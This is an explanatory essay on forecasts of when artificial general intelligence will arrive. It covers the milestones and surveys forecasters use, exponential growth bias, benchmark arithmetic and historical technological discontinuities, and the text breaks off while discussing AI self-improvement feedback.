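# Is strong AI further away than people expect? The arguments over timelines and underestimated progress

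## What is being forecast, and what people expect

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that could do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Most companies and researchers now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a computer running the right program would have a mind, but forecasters consider only what the system can do.

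A "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. One side of the debate holds that people underestimate AI progress, because exponential growth looks ordinary to those living through it and may end in an abrupt change. The other side expects strong AI later than popular predictions suggest, because today's systems lack some abilities, the inputs to progress will run short, or the economy adapts slowly. Both sides compare their dates with what people expect, and in late 2026 those expectations range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because forecasters are predicting different milestones.

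### Which milestone

Some milestones concern only the work of AI companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that became widely known in 2025 for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is the "Superhuman AI Researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Only the group's broadest milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), amounts to strong AI. It is an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work.

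The narrower two matter because of what they might lead to. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would use it to build better AI and quickly reach TED-AI. Forecasters who accept this argument would expect strong AI soon after automated research, while those who doubt it could expect a long gap between the two.

The heads of the AI companies use looser definitions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test, described in The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026), is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which he pictures in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as 50 million people, all far more capable than any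 Nobel Prize winner. Anthropic was more exact in its March 2025 advice to the US government, which the AI safety group Redwood Research quotes. The advice described intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

The most demanding definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes experts on AI, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

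- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this hard to satisfy, since one difficult occupation can delay the date. The institute also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so a forecaster has to allow time for people to notice it and settle their disagreements.

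Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI. According to Longterm Wiki, the second requires a system to pass a very hard Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), score well on two sets of test questions covering academic subjects and coding, and use a robot body to assemble a complicated model car. An AI could meet the institute's definition but fail this one because it has no robot body. It could also pass the academic tests but be unable to do most jobs.

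The institute's survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, shows how much the choice of milestone matters. Both experts and superforecasters put AGI about twenty years later than AI that can do long software tasks. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050. Superforecasters gave 2028 for the software tasks and 2047 for AGI.

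### How to read a date

A forecast given as a single year can mean either the most likely year (the mode) or the date by which arrival is as likely as not (the median). Suppose a forecaster gives strong AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 5% in 2031, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2028, but the median is the end of 2031.

Confusion between a forecaster's median and most likely year has distorted press coverage. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was already 2028. The authors kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. Around the start of 2026, several newspapers compared that old most likely year with his newer median. Lifland and colleagues objected to that comparison in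 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026).

A median also doesn't show how lopsided a forecast can be. In August 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the median for an Automated Coder at January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would come by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. That range extends about two and a half years before the median and about forty years after it.

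Forecast dates also depend on their assumptions. The institute's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls to roughly 40% (half of 80%). The experts gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, so without it the 50% date would fall in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it.

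Most forecasts that strong AI will arrive in the next few years rely on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double is called its doubling time. If an AI can finish one-hour tasks today, and the length of the tasks it can finish has a doubling time of six months, it will be able to finish four-hour tasks in one year, sixteen-hour tasks in two years, and 1,024-hour tasks, about half a year of full-time work, in five years. If the length grew by one hour every six months instead, it would reach eleven hours in five years.

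The August forecast of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead includes a simple calculation of this kind, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and would have to reach 20 for an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and track the remainder, which he estimated doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

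Charts of such growth usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each AI model from many benchmarks, works in much the same way in the AI Futures Project's model. Each tenfold increase in training computation adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. The group also found that the leading AI developer's annual revenue had multiplied by ten for every 15 points, so a small percentage rise in the score can accompany a large rise in revenue.

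### Who expects what

Company leaders give some of the earliest dates for broad milestones, and prediction is not their only aim. Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

In 2025 OpenAI set public targets of an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher about eighteen months later (The Decoder, *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 29 September 2026 that the company had reached the first goal (Constantin 2026, *We now have an AI research intern*). For March 2028, OpenAI had written in June 2026 only that AI systems may be doing a considerable part of its research alongside its staff. The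 Chinese technology outlet 新智元 pointed out in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) that OpenAI released this plan on the day it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing.

The table sets the most recent dates side by side, with what each forecaster had in mind.

| Who | When | Milestone | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Tom's Guide |
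| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | "Powerful AI", above Nobel level | Perhaps 2027 or 2028, possibly "considerably further out" | Amodei |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | AI does a considerable part of OpenAI's research | March 2028 | 新智元 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI, all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
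| Metaculus community | Between July and October 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 (middle half: September 2026 to November 2029) | Metaculus |
| Metaculus community | Between July and October 2026 | General AI, with robotics | Median November 2030 (middle half: March 2028 to October 2036) | Metaculus |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if this century | Forecasting Research Institute |
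| Experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065), if this century | Forecasting Research Institute |
| US public | April–May 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Median 2037 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier in November, after the evaluation group METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz also took the estimate seriously but did not go as far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found a consensus among people who work on AI safety that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

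The table has no separate row for academic AI researchers. The institute's experts include them alongside industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so 2050 is the median of a mixed group. These experts also disagreed with one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that this disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. They also found that the great majority of the forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning of.

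The Metaculus date for general AI is about twenty years earlier than the experts' date for AGI, even though the Metaculus question requires a robot and the institute's does not. The Metaculus test questions are much easier to pass than a comparison with strong professionals in every office job, which probably explains part of the gap. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and people who are very interested in AI may be more likely to answer these. Both sets of forecasts were made before METR's November estimate, and the forecasters might give earlier dates now.

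The public forecast concerns a much lower bar than strong AI, so it isn't comparable to the others as an AGI date. On that same question, the public's median date was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. The public also expected less of AI by 2040. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, the public's average rating was 7.25, compared with 8.06 for experts who answered the same question.

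Whether strong AI is "further away than people expect" depends on whose expectations are meant. A forecast of 2040, for example, is later than Hassabis's but earlier than the median expert's.

### Speed and distance

Every timeline combines an estimate of how fast AI is improving with an estimate of how far it has to go. In Kokotajlo's calculation, the doubling time is the speed, and the gap between an uplift of 2 and an uplift of 20 is the distance. If uplift had to reach 200, the same arithmetic would give about 38 months instead of 21, moving the date from May 2028 to the autumn of 2029. On a steady exponential, a tenfold error in the required uplift therefore shifts the date by less than a year and a half. Forecasters who expect strong AI decades from now need a reason other than a longer distance. They may think that growth will slow, or that the quantity on the chart leaves out something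 a strong AI must have.

The second possibility troubles even forecasters with short timelines. The AI Futures Project used to rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Time horizons have grown quickly, and METR can measure them. But the group concluded that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Without knowing that, forecasters can't use the growth rate to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, however precisely they measure it.

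Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* draws the same distinction among people who forecast benchmark scores. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence, a near equivalent of AGI, before 2030 tended to predict faster gains. But someone can expect equally fast gains and still think AGI is far off, because they consider benchmarks a poor measure of progress towards it. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland's timelines and those of the company Mechanize.

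Someone can therefore consistently think that most people underestimate AI progress and that strong AI is a long way off. The institute's experts come close to holding both views. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their estimate of how important AI will be by 2040. They expected AI to manage a software task that takes a person a full working day by 2030, but still put AGI twenty years after that.

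## The argument that steady exponential progress is underestimated

Many people who expect strong AI soon argue that AI abilities have grown exponentially for years and that almost everyone, including the people who build the systems, is bad at seeing where such growth leads. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who previously worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs, made this case in a short September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared talk of an AI bubble with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when politicians and journalists still treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility, although anyone who extended the trend in case numbers could see it coming.

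Schrittwieser thought people were misjudging AI in a similar way. Some notice that it makes mistakes when programming or designing websites and conclude that it will never do these things as well as a person, forgetting that a few years earlier it could not do them at all. Others try two successive models, find little difference in ordinary conversation and decide that progress has stopped.

He preferred to extrapolate from measurements. METR's time horizon for software tasks was then doubling about every seven months. Software might be a special case, so he also used GDPval, OpenAI's test of work tasks from 44 occupations, on which the best models were already close to human experts. He predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, that at least one would match experts across many industries by the end of that year, and that models would often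 outperform experts by the end of 2027.

### Why each step looks ordinary

A quantity that doubles every year grows by the same proportion from year three to year four as from year thirteen to year fourteen, so an exponential has no special point at which it takes off. On an ordinary chart the curve seems to lie flat for a long time and then bend sharply upwards, but the position of the bend depends on the height of the axis. Redrawing the chart five years later, with an axis tall enough for the new values, moves the bend to the right and makes the steep part of the old chart look flat. Sam Altman of OpenAI described this in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing that the curve looks vertical when facing forwards and flat when facing back, though it is one smooth curve.

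People inside an AI company compare each model with the one before it. On a steady exponential, the proportional improvement is roughly the same each time, so the latest step feels much like the last. People outside see only what the company releases, so they see fewer steps and see them later. According to the argument, both groups therefore expect the future to add about as much as the recent past did.

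Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every six months and stands at 1 today. It was about 0.89 a month ago and 0.5 six months ago. An employee who expects every month to add as much as the last one did will forecast 3.6 in two years. An outsider who expects every six months to add as much as the last six did will forecast 3. If the doubling continues, the true figure will be 16. The employee's closer view hardly helps, because both forecasters extend a straight line from a curve that keeps getting steeper.

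Accounts from inside the companies partly support this. In November 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, commented on METR's study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that outsiders find it difficult to get a strong sense of the pace because most research happens inside the leading companies. AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, he wrote, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He didn't suggest that progress felt ordinary, though, and he thought the pace could increase further. Outsiders also face the problem that companies hold stronger models than they release, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

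A survey of AI use that METR (2026) published in May is better evidence that people who use AI expect too small a next step. Respondents estimated how much AI had multiplied the value of their work. On average, they answered 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. That forecast is lower than both a straight line through the first two figures, which gives 2.7, and growth by a constant factor, which gives 3.1. It may still turn out right, because METR suspects that the highest estimates of present value are overstated. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any subgroup, perhaps because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps their productivity.

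### How low benchmark scores hide progress

Benchmark scores make the problem worse because they can't go above 100%. A model that scores 60% can't double its score, but its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) can keep doubling. A score of 2%, for example, corresponds to odds of 1 to 49. The table shows a benchmark on which the odds double every period.

| Period | Odds of success | Score | Points gained |
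|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% | |
| 1 | 2 to 49 | 4% | 2 |
| 2 | 4 to 49 | 8% | 4 |
| 3 | 8 to 49 | 14% | 6 |
| 4 | 16 to 49 | 25% | 11 |
| 5 | 32 to 49 | 40% | 15 |
| 6 | 64 to 49 | 57% | 17 |
| 7 | 128 to 49 | 72% | 15 |
| 8 | 256 to 49 | 84% | 12 |
| 9 | 512 to 49 | 91% | 7 |

The first three steps add 12 points and the next four add 58, although the model improves at the same rate throughout. A forecaster in period 3 who extends the average gain of 4 points a step will expect 30% in period 7, when the true score is 72%. Later, linear forecasts become too high. Extending the 15-point gain of period 7 gives a score above 100% two periods later. The last step in the table adds only 7 points, which can look like a slowdown.

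Benjamin Todd, who in March 2025 published a long article on the chances of AGI by 2030, has admitted to misreading low scores in this way. Reviewing his forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) wrote that he had not fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. He was doubling scores, whereas the table doubles odds, but the difference is small at the low end, where doubling the odds takes 2% to just under 4% and 10% to 18%. One of the benchmarks he discusses is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. In odds, that is a rise from 2:3 to about 16:1, or roughly four and a half doublings in nine months.

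However, steady doubling of the odds is an assumption that real benchmarks can violate. Their questions may come in clusters of similar difficulty, or some may have wrong answer keys that no model can match. Low scores are also noisy. On a test of 300 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% means six more correct answers, which could be luck. A forecaster who treats every such rise as a doubling will sometimes extrapolate from chance.

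### Exponential growth bias

Psychologists have studied people's difficulty with exponential curves since the 1970s, under the name exponential growth bias. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman defined it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes this definition and adds that even people with an advanced education in mathematics make the error.

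In the best-known experiment, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed psychology students at Penn State an index of pollution for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked the students to predict intuitively what the index would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is 22,026.

Most people came nowhere near it. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) restated the 1975 results with a simple model. If a series grows by a factor of e^b a year, people predict as though it grew by α × e^(βb). Here β is the share of the true exponent they take into account, and α is a general readiness to name large numbers. A perfect forecaster would have 1 for both. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1, a person who saw the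 pollution figures would predict growth by a factor of about 1.22 a year, reaching roughly 400. From a graph, the same person would predict about 180, barely above the last value shown.

People did much better when the series fell. Timmers and Wagenaar showed students in Utrecht sequences such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the correct value five years later is 3. The median student accounted for between 54% and 65% of the exponent, and the best quarter made accurate predictions. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested presenting growth as decline where possible, for example by reporting the average time between crimes instead of the number of crimes. AI progress could similarly be reported as the falling cost of having a machine do a fixed task.

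The next experiment bears most directly on AI companies, where staff see far more intermediate models than the public does. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed 128 students at Leiden the same curves as three, five or seven numbers. One group might see 3, 20, 148 and another 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148, with 20 seconds to answer each problem. The more numbers students saw, the lower their forecasts. Those who saw three numbers predicted values about three times as high as those who saw seven, and were more accurate. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this because they thought people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when more points on the same curve are shown. However, the students who saw three numbers were no more sensitive to the growth rate, only more willing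 to name a large number.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested this bias in the second half of March 2020, while coronavirus cases in the United States were growing exponentially. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), they asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. In another study, they told all participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then asked for the number fifteen days ahead, which is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. People who first estimated the number on four intermediate dates gave final answers 173% higher than people who estimated only the final number. Knowing the doubling time was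 not enough unless people also worked through the doublings.

Later experiments found the same error. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots, some by pointing and some by naming a number. They extended straight lines accurately, but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, as AI benchmark results usually are. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports an experiment with payments for accuracy, in which participants also greatly overestimated how good their answers were.

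Most of these were quick, intuitive judgements, and some of the experimenters told people not to use formal rules. Professional forecasters have spreadsheets and logarithmic charts, which make an exponential easy to extend, so the bias should affect them less than it affects the public, or an engineer relying on a general impression of the pace of progress. It does not disappear, judging by Todd's mistake with low scores.

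### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

If insiders and outsiders differ only in how they extend the curve, they should agree about the present and disagree about the future. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with a Morning Consult poll of 10,980 US adults, and put mostly the same questions to its own staff, 1,334 of whom answered. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public.

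Anthropic staff and the public disagreed much less about current AI than about its future. About a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Asked about 2027, nine in ten staff expected it to do so, but only 38% of the public did. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of the public thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

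On average, staff thought AI would be able to do the work in 75% of their own working hours by 2030, while American workers thought 28%. Sacher and colleagues found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. The two groups seem to reason similarly about the economy but start from different assumptions about AI. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median implied US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this gap.

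The public sample came from an opt-in online panel, weighted to match the population, and missed adults who don't use the internet. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the percentages exclude those answers. Staff couldn't choose "don't know" but could skip questions. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. Neither the differences between the samples nor this rise comes close to explaining a gap of about fifty points.

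Still, the results fit part of the argument poorly. If insiders also underestimated exponential growth, and the Leiden experiment carried over to AI, staff who watch every small improvement should give lower forecasts than the public, but they gave far higher ones. Perhaps they see charts of the trend and its calculated growth rate, and no longer rely on intuition. The public's forecasts also don't seem to extend the recent past in a straight line. Nearly two in five expect Nobel-level discoveries within about four years, and Sacher and colleagues describe US adults as expecting rapid progress.

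Experience with AI may explain some of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought that by 2030 it would be able to do at least seven of the survey's eight tasks, which ranged from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among those who had never used it, 28% thought so, and among Anthropic's staff, 96% did. But enthusiasts may also be more likely to take up AI, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

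Selection is a still more serious worry for the staff themselves, since someone who expected AI to stall in 2027 would have little reason to join Anthropic. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center reported a similar divide, with AI experts far more optimistic about the technology than the public. Anthropic's employees also have a stake. TecnoAndroid points out that the market value of companies like Anthropic depends largely on what people expect AI to do, and in the autumn of 2026 the company was preparing to list its shares.

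Loyalty to the company alone would probably have raised the staff's estimates of today's AI too, and it didn't, at least for the scientific study. But claims about today's AI are easier to check than claims about 2030, so optimism has more room to affect the forecast. The 91% is reasonable evidence of what people close to the technology believe, but weaker evidence that they are right, because selection would have made this group optimistic whether or not the trend was going to continue.

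### From the bias to a forecast

Even conclusive evidence that people underestimate exponential growth would not show that AI progress will stay exponential. Wagenaar and Timmers asked their students what value a process would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". That condition made 22,026 the right answer to the pollution problem. Real pollution might have levelled off, in which case a guess of 400 could have been closer to the true value.

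Schrittwieser's own comparison, the pandemic, shows the difficulty. American cases reached about 200,000 at the end of March 2020. Someone who applied the lesson of Lammers and colleagues by doubling that figure every three days would have forecast 6.4 million by the middle of April. The reported count was then below 700,000, partly because people had begun to keep apart. Schrittwieser was right that the early growth was a good reason to expect a pandemic, but extrapolating it gave the wrong case numbers within two weeks.

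Some researchers doubt that COVID-19 infections grew exponentially even before lockdowns. In *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge*, a straight line accounted for 96% of the variation in daily new infections in Germany before its lockdown, and an exponential for only 42%. This objection is weaker than it looks, because if daily new cases rise in a straight line, the total still rises roughly with the square of time. The people who expected trouble were right that cases would climb, though they were wrong about the shape of the curve.

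The gap between an exponential and a nearly exponential curve is small at first but grows large. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* models epidemics in which growth per day is a constant times the number of cases raised to a power p. Growth is exactly exponential when p is 1, and the simulations use a p of 0.96. Starting from one case, with a rate of 0.4 a day, the exponential curve reaches 7.4 cases after five days and the slower curve 6.8, a difference few people could detect in real data. After 25 days, the exponential curve reaches about 22,000 cases and the slower curve about 4,500.

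An AI forecast that covers a few doublings is therefore much safer than one that needs fifteen. Schrittwieser's prediction for mid-2026 required only about two doublings, from tasks of roughly two hours to tasks of eight. Kokotajlo's calculation for an Automated Coder requires a little over four. Anyone who accepts the chart in either case but expects a much later date has to explain what will slow the growth within the next few doublings, not just warn that exponentials always end.

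Some caution about the trend is reasonable and does not come from misreading exponentials. Todd's second reason for his low forecasts is that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so he often forecast something in between. The faster rate held, and his forecasts were too low. A better feel for exponential growth would not have settled which trend to extend.

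## The argument that change will come as a jump

An exponential curve is smooth, so exponential progress in AI is different from discontinuous progress, although people often confuse the two. A forecaster who expects only exponential progress can extend the past trend, but one who expects a discontinuity thinks a new system will at some point perform far above it.

Growth can also speed up while remaining continuous. World economic output over the past 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, according to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, even though the Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion on a scale of millennia. Discontinuous progress requires a sudden step in what AI can do, or in how quickly it improves. Such a step could bring strong AI earlier than any trend suggests, but it would not necessarily happen soon.

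AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical evidence about the future of AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it skips. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new machine that reaches 800 today has added 200 units. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the trend is exponential and the quantity doubles every year, a system about 1,000 times better than last year's has made ten years of progress in one, which is a discontinuity of nine years.

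### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had at least one equal to a hundred or more. Many of these jumps came from sparse or noisy records, so the researchers also judized whether each was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that passed this test with a jump of more than a century.

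| Event | What changed | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | The tallest structure went from 13 to 62.5 metres | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | A short message crossed in hours instead of over a week | About 2,100 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship | About 400 |
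| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | It restored the link after the first cable failed | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | German shells rose to about 42 kilometres | About 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | It was about four times as fast as the quickest liner | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Its main span was nearly twice the earlier record | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight went from about 2 times that of TNT to about 4,500 times | About 7,000 |
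| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes | About 500 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | The highest working temperature went from about 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 |

These figures overstate how often technology jumps, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain a discontinuity. *A prior for technological discontinuities* examined 50 technologies and estimated that about 4 would show a large, clear discontinuity, and even that may be too high. Neither of the AI trends in the AI Impacts survey jumped. The ratings of the best chess programs never ran more than about four years ahead of trend, and AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 win in an image-labelling contest set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead.

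The size of a jump also depends on which curve the analyst extends. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially or in a straight line. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and extending that curve shrinks the lead to 11 or 13 years.

Grace found that jumps were much more common in trends that measured a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. A record in one feature can be a side effect of pursuing another goal, as when the Paris Gun, built to frighten Parisians, reached a record altitude. AI companies compete directly on how capable their models are, so the lower average is probably the better guide for AI.

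One of Grace's findings supports the expectation of sudden change. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She concludes that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

### How gradual work produces abrupt results

In January 2016 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at the board game Go five games to none the previous October. Until the announcement, outsiders knew only of programs that played like strong amateurs. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Both results shocked the public, but the team at DeepMind had seen the program improve from version to version.

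Secrecy doesn't explain all of AlphaGo's lead. In a September 2021 online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could destroy humanity, Paul Christiano attributed the jump to increased effort. Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, said that individual programmers had set the earlier records before a large laboratory took up the problem. He estimated that the jump was worth a few years of progress, but admitted he didn't know the details. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky six days later, he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

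Thresholds can also turn steady improvement into a sudden change. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But planes needed another 16 years to gain enough range, and they became faster over that time, so the speed of Atlantic crossings jumped when they could finally make the trip. Grace points out that missiles followed a similar pattern, and that anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump of 1957.

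For AI, reliability may be a threshold of this kind. Suppose a task has a fixed number of steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. The chance of finishing is then the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 0% |
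| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A firm gains little from a system that fails two times in three, because someone has to check everything and redo most of it. If the system succeeds 90% of the time, the firm may hand over the whole job. On a ten-step job, that improvement can come from raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99%, which looks modest to anyone scoring single steps.

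The same arithmetic limits how sudden the change can be. To go from 10% to 90% success on the ten-step task, a system has to cut its error rate per step from about 21% to 1%, which would take more than four years if developers halved the rate every year. Success on the 100-step task comes later but rises at much the same pace. An AI that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better than the figures in the table. Tasks of different lengths would also become practical at different times, which would smooth the effect on the economy.

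If AI systems help to build better AI systems, the feedback could produce a sharper change. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons is a fixed multiple of the one before. A small change in that multiple can decide whether the reaction dies out or explodes. After 10,000 generations, a multiple of 0.999 reduces the number of neutrons to about 1/22,000 of what it was, while a multiple of 1.001 increases it about 22,000-fold.

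Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* questions the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, because AI research has no equivalent of neutrons dying away. An AI that finds an improvement keeps it. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker to find, because the AI is now cleverer, or slower, because it has already found the easy ones.

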